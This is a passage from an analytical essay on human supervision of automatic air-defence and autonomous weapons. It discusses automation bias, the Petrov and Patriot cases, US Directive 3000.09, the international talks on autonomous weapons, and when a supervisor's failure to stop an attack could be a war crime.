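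In two laboratory experiments, the measure closely tracked both what participants contributed and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better machine, which they overruled too often. The measure shows why a veto may be a formality, but it doesn't measure blame. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%, and a supervisor who had a duty to check and never did would score close to zero.

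### Why Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Coco uses his decision as an example of healthy caution towards a machine.

Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning. The system had reported only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. The system was also new, and ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches. The small number of missiles was probably the best evidence of a false alarm, because a malfunction could easily produce five false launches, but a country starting a nuclear war would be unlikely to fire so few. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence, because the radars couldn't yet have detected missiles still below the horizon.

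Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. He was still right to report a false alarm, because a mistaken report of an attack could have led to nuclear war, and radar would confirm or rule out the missiles within minutes. If the missiles had been real, his reasoning would have been just as good, but few people would have praised it.

Unlike a supervisor on the loop, he had minutes to think, and the Soviet Union wouldn't launch its missiles automatically if he did nothing. A supervisor with the same doubts about an automatic weapon would have to act on them before it fired.

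### Judging someone who ignored a warning

Suppose two supervisors each let a weapon destroy a friendly aircraft after an alarm. The first had practised with an alarm that was right 91% of the time, had learned how the weapon fails, had no other tasks and had 30 seconds to act. The second had an alarm that was right 9% of the time, had been trained to trust the system, as Patriot crews had been in 2003, and had 8 seconds to act while also answering the radio. Both could be said to have ignored the warning, but only the first clearly failed to do what most competent people would have done.

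A fair test therefore has to establish how reliable the alarm was, what the training covered, what else the supervisor was doing and how much time he had. Reliability should include the alarm's record at that post, because a supervisor learns from the alarms he has heard as well as from the manufacturer's figures. The time should run from when he could first have understood the warning, which may be several seconds after it sounded. Kahn and colleagues, in their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, note that time limits, workload and stress can make automation bias worse or sometimes reduce it, so an investigator can't assume that a busy supervisor was careless.

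Investigators could also replay the same displays in a simulator to other qualified operators, without telling them what had happened. The supervisor's failure would look like negligence if nine in ten stopped the weapon, but if only one in ten did, it would be hard to say that a reasonable operator would have acted differently. Investigators would need to interpret the result carefully, because the volunteers would know that no real missile was coming, and because a whole profession can fall into bad habits. Nearly all of Mosier's pilots, for example, shut down the engine, which by their own account was the wrong decision.

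Public reactions may be a poor guide to how much blame a supervisor deserves for failing to intervene. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. That leniency makes sense for a bystander, but a supervisor's job is to intervene. If he had a reliable alarm, proper training and enough time, it is not much of an excuse that he only failed to press a button.

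## Rules on what supervision must include

Supervisors can't provide their own training, alarms or time to act, so rules on supervision mostly have to bind the armed forces that assign them. The United States has had such rules since 2012. The ICRC and others have proposed stricter ones, but no treaty sets a standard. In November 2026, governments gave themselves two more years to draft one.

### Six requirements in the US directive

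The American rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the department replaced with a revised version of the same name in 2023. Garamone (2023), writing for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the directive's core as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, also found no radical change. But the revision changed some of what a supervisor can expect.

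| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status feedback | "Traceable" | "Transparent", on a display that makes clear, for example, which actions are the operator's and which the system's |
| Training | Operators certified in the system's capabilities and the rules for using it | Same |
| Switching on and off | Clear procedures for trained operators | Same |
| Time and area | Finish within the intended time, or else stop or get operator input | Same, but for the intended area as well |
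| Abort | Operator of a supervised weapon can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage" | Same |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing targets | No such clause |

The new wording about displays addresses the mistake that apparently led to the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18. If the Patriot tactical director's own screen had shown that readying the launchers would let the automatic mode fire, he might not have given the order to ready them.

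Most of the other requirements leave difficult details unspecified. "Clear procedures" for deactivation could mean a button that cancels one engagement or a switch that shuts down the whole battery. The services must certify their operators, but the directive sets no minimum number of training hours or simulated failures. It also sets no minimum time for a supervisor to act.

The limits on time and area depend least on the supervisor. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator, so the limits work even if the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

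The 2023 version also requires the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Such a rule might have led to more testing after Patriot crews saw false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion, but the crews would still have needed someone to warn them in the meantime.

### A shorter route for defensive weapons

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons from this review if they defended crewed platforms or occupied sites against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and didn't select people as targets. These weapons must still meet the general requirements on displays, training and testing, but they go through ordinary procurement channels.

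The 2023 version restricts this exemption to "materiel" targets, which presumably still include crewed aircraft. It also extends the exemption from review to weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, even though a mistaken shot is harder to justify in their defense. By the formula used earlier, a supervisor should stop many more doubtful engagements when the ship has nobody aboard, because losing it would do much less harm.

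The exemption now also covers networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects and its supervisor may depend on a communications link. The 2012 clause on lost links applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, which it barred from starting to choose their own targets if communications failed. A weapon that did so would no longer fit the 2023 definition of semi-autonomous, so dropping the clause may matter little for those weapons.

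Neither version specifies what a supervised autonomous weapon must do when its supervisor loses contact. If it keeps firing, no human is supervising it, but if it stops, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. Iran also accepted that risk in its procedure for Tor-M1 crews. A commander could decide this in advance for each post, perhaps letting a weapon continue over open sea but requiring it to stop near an airport.

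The Pentagon may soon revise these rules again, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive.

### What the ICRC adds

*Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020), written for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, compares what governments and organizations meant by human control. The ICRC has one of the more detailed definitions. It calls for people to keep control during development, at activation and while the weapon operates. While the weapon operates, the operator needs a link that lets him cancel an attack or change the criteria for engaging targets, so a weapon that has lost its link would fail the ICRC's standard.

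The ICRC also requires that the assumptions behind a plan remain true until the attack. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two were still returning. Under the ICRC's approach, someone would have had to keep checking that this was true for as long as the ship might fire.

The ICRC's standard also separates predictability from reliability. A weapon is predictable if people can foresee what it will do in given circumstances, and reliable if it seldom malfunctions. According to the official account, the Phalanx that hit USS *Missouri* may have been working as designed when it locked on to chaff, but the crew hadn't foreseen the result. Because every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, the ICRC recommends limiting each weapon's tasks, targets, area and movement, as well as the time between activation and the use of force. A normally-off mode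 limits that time.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is much less specific. States that endorse it agree to train people to understand the limits of military AI and to reduce automation bias. They also agree to provide safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene.

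The declaration mentions automation bias and the US directive doesn't, which is still an advance. But the value of mentioning it depends on the training, because just telling Skitka's students to verify every instruction didn't help.

### Which standards fit into 15 seconds

The organizations that Musco Eklund studied set different standards for when a person must be able to intervene, ranging from having "sufficient time" to keeping control "at all times". The slower missile from the earlier time budget illustrates the difference. If the radar detects it at 12 km, the supervisor has 15 seconds between classification and the last moment to launch.

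The table applies each standard to three weapons: one that fires as soon as it has classified the target, one that waits up to 15 seconds, and one that waits and also has an abort command. The entries are judgments about hypothetical designs, and the organizations might disagree with them.

| Standard | Fires at once | Waits | Waits and can abort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States: before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" | Only if one wrong shot is acceptable | Yes | Yes |
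| Article 36, a British campaign group: "potential for timely intervention" | No | Probably | Yes |
| ICRC: sufficient time before the weapon fires | No | Yes, for a simple check | Yes, for a simple check |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots: "sufficient time for deliberation" | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| iPRAW, an independent expert panel: "at any point in time" | No | Not after launch | Yes |
| Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries: direct control "at all times" | No | No | Doubtful, since the weapon chooses its targets |

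A supervisor who is already watching and knows where to look can apply a rule such as "cancel if the second radar disagrees" in fifteen seconds, but can hardly deliberate in that time. A gun can't meet the standards that require control after firing, because nobody can recall its rounds.

Waiting also weakens the defense. Suppose the crew wants to fire a second interceptor if the first misses, and needs 2 seconds to see the miss. The first must leave within 4.5 seconds of classification. If the weapon waits longer, the supervisor has more time to catch a mistake, but the crew gets only one shot at a real missile. A standard of "sufficient time" doesn't specify whether the supervisor should get 4 seconds or 15.

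Sweden objected that requiring control at all times would rule out ordinary weapons that nobody can call off after launch. Musco Eklund gives the example of artillery shells that release two submunitions over a chosen area. Each submunition detonates if its sensors find an object matching a set profile and otherwise destroys itself. People control the weapon beforehand by choosing the area and the profile, checking the weather and calculating the trajectory.

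This is a good objection to the strictest standard, but it doesn't show that control before launch is enough for every weapon. The person firing the shell makes a decision about one small area shortly before the shell arrives, whereas a captain who leaves an automatic defence on for hours can't know which aircraft will cross its path.

### Levels of control and the risk of runaway failure

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules instead of one standard for every weapon. The rules set one of five levels of control based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works.

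| Level | What the person does | When they might allow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets a program suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves a target the program selects | Planned attacks on known military targets, or places without civilians, such as some deserts and seas |
| 4 | Supervises and can override the program | Defence of occupied sites or vehicles |
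| 5 | Nothing after activation | Almost never |

For example, a rule might allow level 4 for a gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles on the open sea, but require level 3 if the ship is under a busy air route. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require more control over weapons that loiter in search of targets, operate in swarms or learn how to make decisions, because such weapons are harder to predict. The exception they make for defensive weapons is narrower than the Pentagon's, which also covers uncrewed vessels.

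They want human control to prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, to allow someone to be held accountable, and to ensure that a person makes the moral decision. But they acknowledge that some split-second defences may be too fast for a person to follow. They suggest displays that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. Such a display might speed up the check, but it could just as easily show a wrong classification in a reassuring colour. The "if" part of each rule should also include the time available, since a person can't use a level 4 veto without enough time.

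International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, doesn't explicitly require any particular type or degree of human intervention, according to McFarland in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*. It does impose duties on people, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack in some circumstances. McFarland concludes that these people must have enough information and enough influence over the weapon to carry out their duties. He treats this as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for developments that make a violation unacceptably likely and responds to them.

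One risk he identifies is "runaway failure", which can occur if nobody can intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation. Suppose a faulty battery fires at a friendly aircraft every 4 seconds, and its supervisor needs 15 seconds to recognize the first mistake and stop the weapon. By then it has fired four times. If it had to stop after two shots until someone enabled it again, the fault would cause at most two mistaken shots, however slowly the supervisor reacted. The limit could be disastrous in a real mass attack, so a commander might set it low in quiet periods and raise it when a raid begins.

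### Letting a commander back into the loop

In *Reentering the Loop*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp expect that states will eventually use weapons with no human on the loop. They argue that states should still build in a way for commanders to take back control. Their example is the 1983 false alarm, when Petrov considered evidence that the warning system couldn't take into account.

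Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate more to intervene as weapons become more accurate, so they want armed forces to encourage intervention when it is warranted. They would also penalize anyone who wrongly stops a properly working weapon or causes it to act unlawfully, but they would excuse any intervention that was justified in the circumstances, even if it turned out badly.

They propose no matching penalty for a commander who unjustifiably fails to intervene, which could discourage commanders from using the power to re-enter. If a wrong engagement and a wrong stop would do equal harm, a commander should stop an engagement whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 50%. If fear of punishment makes a wrong stop count twice as much to him as a wrong engagement, he will wait until that chance exceeds about 67%. The exception for justified interventions would reduce this effect, but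 only if commanders trusted investigators to apply it fairly.

Re-entry also takes time, because someone who hasn't been watching must first find out what the weapon is doing. Re-entry could work for a drone that searches an area for an hour, but an air defence weapon with a 15-second time budget would need someone who was already following the tracks.

### The case for less human involvement

In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks, the United States argued that human control is only a means of ensuring that weapons carry out their commanders' and operators' intentions and that people exercise an appropriate level of judgment. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement may sometimes be more appropriate.

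The paper distinguishes control from judgment. An operator who reflexively approves every strike has control of the weapon but exercises little judgment. If automation takes over his routine tasks, he may have more time to understand the situation. The shootdowns support the claim that an operator can have control without exercising much judgment, since British investigators found that the Patriot crew fired at the Tornado themselves. The shootdowns offer less support for the claim that automation helps operators understand the situation, because it gave that crew a false classification and little help in checking it.

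The paper gives the example of a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground, makes it climb, then returns control to the pilot. It shows that taking control away from a person can serve that person's intentions. But an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, while an unnecessary missile launch can kill everyone aboard an aircraft, so an automatic weapon needs much stronger evidence before it acts.

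Patriot is an awkward example for the American argument. The paper lists it among the weapons that may need less human involvement, and also cites its accidental shootdowns as a reason for better training and closer adherence to procedure. That reasoning fits the loss of the F/A-18, when soldiers broke the procedures for readying the launchers, better than the loss of the Tornado, when the Patriot crew followed their training and the rules they had.

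The United States also opposed new international standards because control systems vary widely and technology could soon make any standard obsolete. This is a strong objection to requiring the same number of seconds to intervene for every weapon, but a much weaker one to requiring each state to work out how much time a supervisor will have to intervene with a particular weapon and what the weapon will do if the link fails.

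Finally, the paper argues that commanders and operators remain responsible for their decisions to use force even when a weapon is autonomous, because machines aren't "intervening moral agents". That may be true of the decision to switch a weapon on, but it doesn't show that anyone had a fair chance to stop a particular shot. If a government justifies brief supervision by citing the weapon's speed, it will find it hard to blame the supervisor for reacting too late.

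### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus and any member can block a proposal. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, train operators and limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale. A working draft in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the word the United States prefers, "judgment", with the one other states insist on, "control", but it leaves open how much time a supervisor needs.

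The talks reached a partial agreement on 21 November 2026 at the convention's Seventh Review Conference. The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but the mandate doesn't guarantee it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

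Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate treaty negotiations. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

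Most air defences would probably fall under those restrictions rather than the ban, so the wording on supervision will matter most for them. States will find it hard to agree on a precise standard. Musco Eklund reports that Russia in 2019 accepted human control as an important limit and mentioned the possibility of intervention, but wanted each state to decide the details. An instrument written on those terms could require a supervisor without requiring that the supervisor have time to intervene.

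States that want stricter rules could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC pointed out that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. Such a treaty wouldn't need the consent of every member of the convention, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out.

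## When failing to stop an attack is a war crime

The law of war already contains a duty to stop some attacks, whatever the Geneva talks produce. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one", or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A soldier who knowingly shoots down a civilian airliner in wartime commits a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether a supervisor who knowingly lets an automatic weapon shoot down the airliner also commits a war crime.

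In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Marta Bo, who researches international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that a supervisor can commit a war crime by failing to stop an attack. Her argument covers only some of the mistakes in the earlier cases. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and the victims of an unlawful attack must be civilians or other people the law protects. The Patriot crews couldn't have committed this crime, however careless they were, because the British and American airmen they killed weren't protected in this way. The passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 were civilians. A defensive shot can count as an attack, because the Protocol's definition includes violence in defence.

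### A duty, a means and a result

Commission by omission means committing a crime by failing to prevent a harm, as if one had caused it by acting. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) gives the example of someone who lets a person drown when a rescue would have been easy. This counts as commission by omission only if the onlooker had a duty to help, which a lifeguard has but a passing stranger in many countries does not.

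Some legal systems call a person with such a duty a "guarantor". Bo (2020) explains in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty can come from having control over a dangerous person or thing. She classes an autonomous weapon as a thing, so its supervisor is in much the same position as the keeper of a dangerous animal.

Liability for failing to intervene requires a duty to intervene, and Article 57 does not make clear whether the supervisor has one. It places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must do so. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, follows commentators who think the clause binds the people carrying out the attack, though she acknowledges that monitoring an attack may not be the same as carrying it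 out. That objection is weaker when no other person is carrying out the attack. Once an automatic weapon is on, the supervisor may be the only person who could learn in time that the target is civilian. Most states also put these duties into their own laws, manuals or rules of engagement, so a prosecutor may not have to rely on Article 57's wording.

The word "apparent" limits the duty. An alarm that is right only 9% of the time, as in one of the earlier examples, doesn't make it apparent that the target is an airliner. But if the duty to verify targets extends to supervisors, the alarm might still require the operator to look at the second display before he has any duty to stop the weapon.

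Breaking either duty isn't a war crime in itself. Bo argues that the duty comes from Article 57 and that the crime is the unlawful attack the supervisor failed to prevent.

The supervisor must also have been able to stop the attack. According to Bo, most national legal systems and the judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia have made this a condition of liability for omissions. She quotes the lawyers Sassòli and Quintin, who consider not just formal authority but who has the "practical possibility to take precautions" and the necessary knowledge of the risks. On that view, assigning someone to supervise a weapon is weak evidence that they could have stopped an attack. If the weapon fires as soon as it has classified a target and nobody can abort the interceptor, the supervisor cannot intervene.

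This condition protects supervisors, but it also rewards bad design. If an army gives its operators a confusing display and three seconds to act, they have a good defence, and nobody is held responsible for the deaths unless prosecutors can convict someone else. Bo proposes a new treaty obligation to ensure human control. States would meet it by giving particular people both a duty to stop unlawful attacks and the means to do so.

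Finally, it must have been possible to prevent the harm by stopping the weapon. Suppose a supervisor should have aborted an interceptor in flight, and the abort command works in 90% of tests. A 90% chance that the abort would have saved the passengers is enough for a civil court, which needs only a probability above one half. It might not be enough for a German criminal court, which requires near certainty that the abort would have prevented the harm.

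How much this matters depends on the definition of the crime. Under the Protocol, an unlawful attack is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, only if it causes death or serious injury. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), directing an attack against civilians is a crime even if they all survive. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, points out that prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that the attack caused casualties. But Bo observes that commission by omission seems to apply only to crimes that require a result. The Protocol's version of the crime is therefore harder to prove but fits her theory better.

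### A clause the drafters deleted

The Protocol requires states to suppress breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". The Rome Statute has no such general rule. Its drafters considered a provision on omissions but deleted it, and Bo reports that scholars still disagree about what the deletion implies.

Delegates may delete a clause because they reject the idea or because they can't agree on the wording, so the deletion alone is weak evidence of what they intended. Other parts of the Statute help the defence more. The Statute expressly makes commanders liable for failing to prevent crimes by their forces, which suggests that the drafters included liability for omissions where they wanted it. Article 22 also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

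A prosecutor could reply that leaving a weapon running is a way of "directing" an attack, the verb the Statute uses for attacks on civilians. Gaeta notes that "directing" seems to cover every step of deciding on an attack, while "launching" or "making" one seems to cover only the use of force itself. If so, the Statute's definition may cover a supervisor even without a general rule on omissions.

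According to Bo, the legal scholar Knut Dörmann takes the narrower view that a failure to suspend an attack is a war crime under the Statute only when it is evidence that the person intended to attack civilians. On that view, a supervisor who watched an airliner approach for a minute and could have cancelled the attack but didn't might be guilty, while one who carelessly failed to notice the airliner would not be.

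The Yugoslavia tribunal had no general clause on omissions in its statute either, but its judges still convicted people for failing to act. In a 2009 appeal judgment, they held that an omission "where there is a legal duty to act can lead to individual criminal responsibility". One of the accused in that case was an army officer who had failed to protect prisoners taken from a hospital in Vukovar, Croatia. That precedent supports Bo's general principle, but the officer had hours to send more guards. The ICC also doesn't have to follow the tribunal, which worked under a different statute.

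### Who launched the attack

Gaeta argues that in many cases liability need not rest on an omission. In her view, whoever uses an autonomous weapon in a military attack performs the criminal act, even if the software picks the wrong target. If a shell malfunctions and lands on a school, the gunner has still launched an attack. Gaeta sees no reason to treat a more sophisticated weapon differently, and thinks the hard question is what the user knew.

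This is convincing for the person who switched the weapon on, but it doesn't cover someone who takes over supervision later. Suppose a captain enables automatic fire at noon, a supervisor takes over the watch at two, and at three the weapon fires at an aircraft that the supervisor has recognized as an airliner. The captain enabled the weapon without knowing it would target an airliner, while the supervisor knew but didn't intervene. Unless a court accepts that the supervisor's inaction can count as an attack, it may be unable to convict either of them of a war crime.

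If the same person enabled the weapon and then supervised it, a court might treat the whole period as one continuing act. English judges did this in *Fagan v. Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969). A driver had stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The judges held that he had committed an assault because the act was still going on when he formed the intent. A weapon in automatic mode is arguably similar, but on a warship or in a missile battery, one person often enables the weapon and another supervises it.

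### Two standards for the guilty mind

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists, such as the civilian status of a target, or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, ICC judges confirmed charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, and held that awareness of a consequence must be close to certainty. They excluded *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent in some legal systems that covers someone who foresees a possible result and goes ahead without aiming for it.

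The ICC's Elements of Crimes, a document that helps its judges apply the Statute, adds that the attacker must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. In the cases of two other Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, ICC judges allowed the indiscriminate nature of an attack to count as evidence of this intent, though Coco stresses that the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area. Anyone who runs an air defence battery under an airline route knows that civilians are in the area, but the battery aims at particular objects that it has classified as missiles, so a mistaken shot is much weaker evidence of intent than shelling a whole town.

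The Statute has a separate crime for attacks on military targets that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. A supervisor might face this charge for letting a weapon destroy a correctly identified drone over a crowded market. Under footnote 37 of the Elements of Crimes, the accused must personally have judged that the harm would be excessive, and it isn't enough that a reasonable person would have. Coco thinks a supervisor affected by automation bias will probably not have made that judgement. The footnote applies only to this crime, so a supervisor who let the weapon fire at the market itself could not rely on it.

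The Protocol's grave breaches require the accused to have acted "wilfully", which is easier to prove. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol interprets the word to include recklessness, in which someone isn't certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". It excludes ordinary negligence. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this interpretation when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo.

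One phrase in the *Galić* judgment also makes the standard less clear. According to Gaeta, the judges thought it was enough that an attacker "should have been aware" of the victim's civilian status. That sounds like negligence, which the judges had ruled out. They partly resolved this conflict by requiring prosecutors, in doubtful cases, to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant, so an attacker who made an understandable mistake would be acquitted.

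The facts of Galić's case were also very different. His forces attacked civilians for nearly two years, so the judges never had to decide how much doubt a person can resolve in eight seconds.

The standard depends on the court. The United States has ratified neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute, so an American supervisor would most likely face a court-martial under American law. Countries that belong to both treaties may have copied either standard into their criminal codes or written their own.

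### When trusting the machine is a defence

Coco asks what would have happened if the aircraft that the Patriot crew mistook for a missile in March 2003 had been civilian. He thinks automation bias would usually protect the operators from liability under the Rome Statute. People who believe a false "missile" symbol don't know that they are attacking civilians, so they can't intend to.

Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. Under the Rome Statute the mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, because what matters is what the accused honestly believed. But judges may doubt that anyone could sincerely make a very unreasonable mistake. A log showing that the supervisor opened the second display and looked at a valid airliner code for ten seconds would make it hard to believe that he thought the aircraft was a missile.

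The same mistake can also be a defence to recklessness, but it is a much weaker one to negligence.

Tim McFarland has suggested letting judges treat wilful blindness as knowledge under Article 30, so that supervisors don't benefit from avoiding finding out. Under the definition that Coco quotes, the accused is wilfully blind if he realized a fact was highly probable but deliberately didn't confirm it so that he could deny knowing it. This doesn't cover a supervisor who thinks there is a one in five chance that the target is an airliner and doesn't check because he is busy with something else.

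Coco replies that wilful blindness could satisfy the knowledge requirement but not the intent requirement. The Elements of Crimes separately list the intention to make civilians the object of an attack, and a person can avoid learning what a target is without wanting it to be civilian. This seems right as a reading of the text, but it has the odd result that a supervisor who didn't care whether he was killing soldiers or civilians would escape a conviction he might have received if he had checked. No ICC judgment had adopted McFarland's reading when Coco wrote in 2023.

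### Four supervisors of one strike

Suppose an automatic air defence battery classifies an airliner as a cruise missile during a war and shoots it down, killing everyone aboard. The supervisor has a button that would cancel this one engagement and an order to press it if the target is civilian. Another officer enabled the automatic mode. The supervisor has 30 seconds to press the button in the first three rows of the table and two seconds in the last. No court has ruled on facts like these, so the results are judgements about how the law would probably apply.

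| The supervisor | Rome Statute | Grave breach under the Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognized the airliner and let the weapon fire | Guilty, if the Statute covers omissions | Guilty |
| Suspected an airliner and deliberately didn't check | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Dismissed an alarm that was usually false | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Had two seconds to react | Not guilty | Not guilty |

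Scholars mostly agree that the supervisor who recognized the airliner had the necessary intent. Coco considers an operator's conduct undoubtedly intentional if they notice the machine's error and take advantage of it. Even Dörmann's narrow reading of the Statute would probably allow a conviction, because a deliberate failure to press the button is good evidence of intent. The defence would have to argue that the Statute doesn't cover omissions at all.

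The case becomes harder if the supervisor's only control shuts down the whole battery and real missiles are also on their way. He may then let the weapon fire to protect his own side, knowing that the passengers will die but not wanting them to. Héctor Olásolo argues that someone who accepts civilian deaths as a necessary consequence of his real aim has enough intent. Kai Ambos argues that the attack must be aimed at civilians. Bo's view is close to Olásolo's, since she counts near certainty as sufficient under both treaties. The supervisor might also argue that he acted in self-defence or out of necessity, which wouldn't be plausible if he could have cancelled the single engagement.

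McFarland and Coco disagree about how the Rome Statute applies to the supervisor who suspected the target was an airliner and didn't check. McFarland's approach would treat him as having known, provided he thought the target was very probably an airliner and avoided confirming it so that he could deny knowing. Even then, he might be acquitted for lack of intent. Under the Protocol, a prosecutor would only need to show that he realized the target might be an airliner and accepted that possibility. He could argue that the risk was justified, because by the formula used earlier it can be right to let a weapon fire despite considerable doubt. But that argument assumes he couldn't learn more before deciding, and he had 30 seconds and a second display he could have checked.

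Whether the supervisor who dismissed the alarm was reckless depends on what he thought at the time. If the alarm was right one time in eleven and he assumed this was another false one, he wasn't aware of the danger. If he thought "there's a one in eleven chance this is an airliner, and I'll risk it", he accepted the possibility of killing civilians, which is recklessness on a literal reading of the ICRC's definition. Few people reason that precisely in an emergency, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he did. The *Galić* test probably protects him anyway, because a reasonable person could have believed the target was a missile when ten out of eleven alarms were false.

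A country could convict the supervisor if its law punished negligence. Coco cites the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, under which negligence requires a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Ignoring a poor alarm for 30 seconds without glancing at another display might qualify, if the supervisor had nothing more urgent to do.

The supervisor with only two seconds to intervene lacked the capacity to act, so a court would not have to decide what he was thinking. He might lose that defence if he caused the shortage of time himself, for example by watching a film while the warning was on his screen. Even then it would be hard to prove more than negligence unless he had realized that looking away could lead to civilian deaths.

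Scholars disagree more about whether anyone else is at fault for the strike. Bo warns that without real human control, crimes will go unpunished. On Gaeta's theory, the officer who enabled the weapon performed the act of attacking, so he could be guilty if he had the required state of mind. At least under a recklessness standard, he would be guilty if he knew that the battery was likely to fire at airliners and left it on under a busy route.

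They also disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the law of war. Abhimanyu Jain argues that hitting a prohibited target through an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't violate the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta and Bo, in *Introduction*, lean towards the traditional reading, under which the ban has express exceptions but none for mistakes. If the supervisor's mistake was reasonable, the supervisor's state would not have violated the ban on Jain's view, but under the traditional reading it could owe compensation even though the supervisor had committed no crime.

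### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international criminal law scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics make too much of these acquittals. A soldier commits no war crime by attacking a civilian car that he sincerely believes is an enemy tank, or if his weapon malfunctions. Heller argues that any accountability gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because machines will misidentify fewer targets.

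There are at least two ways to measure such a gap. Suppose human gunners make 10 mistaken strikes in 1,000 engagements, and the evidence would support a conviction for 2 of them. Suppose also that automatic weapons with supervisors make 4 mistaken strikes in the same number of engagements, and that none would support a conviction.

| Per 1,000 engagements (illustrative) | Human gunners | Supervised automatic weapons |
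| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken strikes | 10 | 4 |
| Strikes for which someone could be convicted | 2 | 0 |
| Strikes for which nobody could be convicted | 8 | 4 |
| Share for which nobody could be convicted | 80% | 100% |

Fewer deaths go unpunished with the automatic weapons, which supports Heller's argument. But the families of those killed have no chance of a conviction, where before they had a one-in-five chance. An army would also have less reason to fear prosecution when deciding how carefully to supervise the weapons.

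Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone could fill in a table like this one. Statistics are lacking on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and a machine's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield. People and machines also cause errors together. The Tornado shootdown could go in either column because both the computer and the crew contributed to the mistake.

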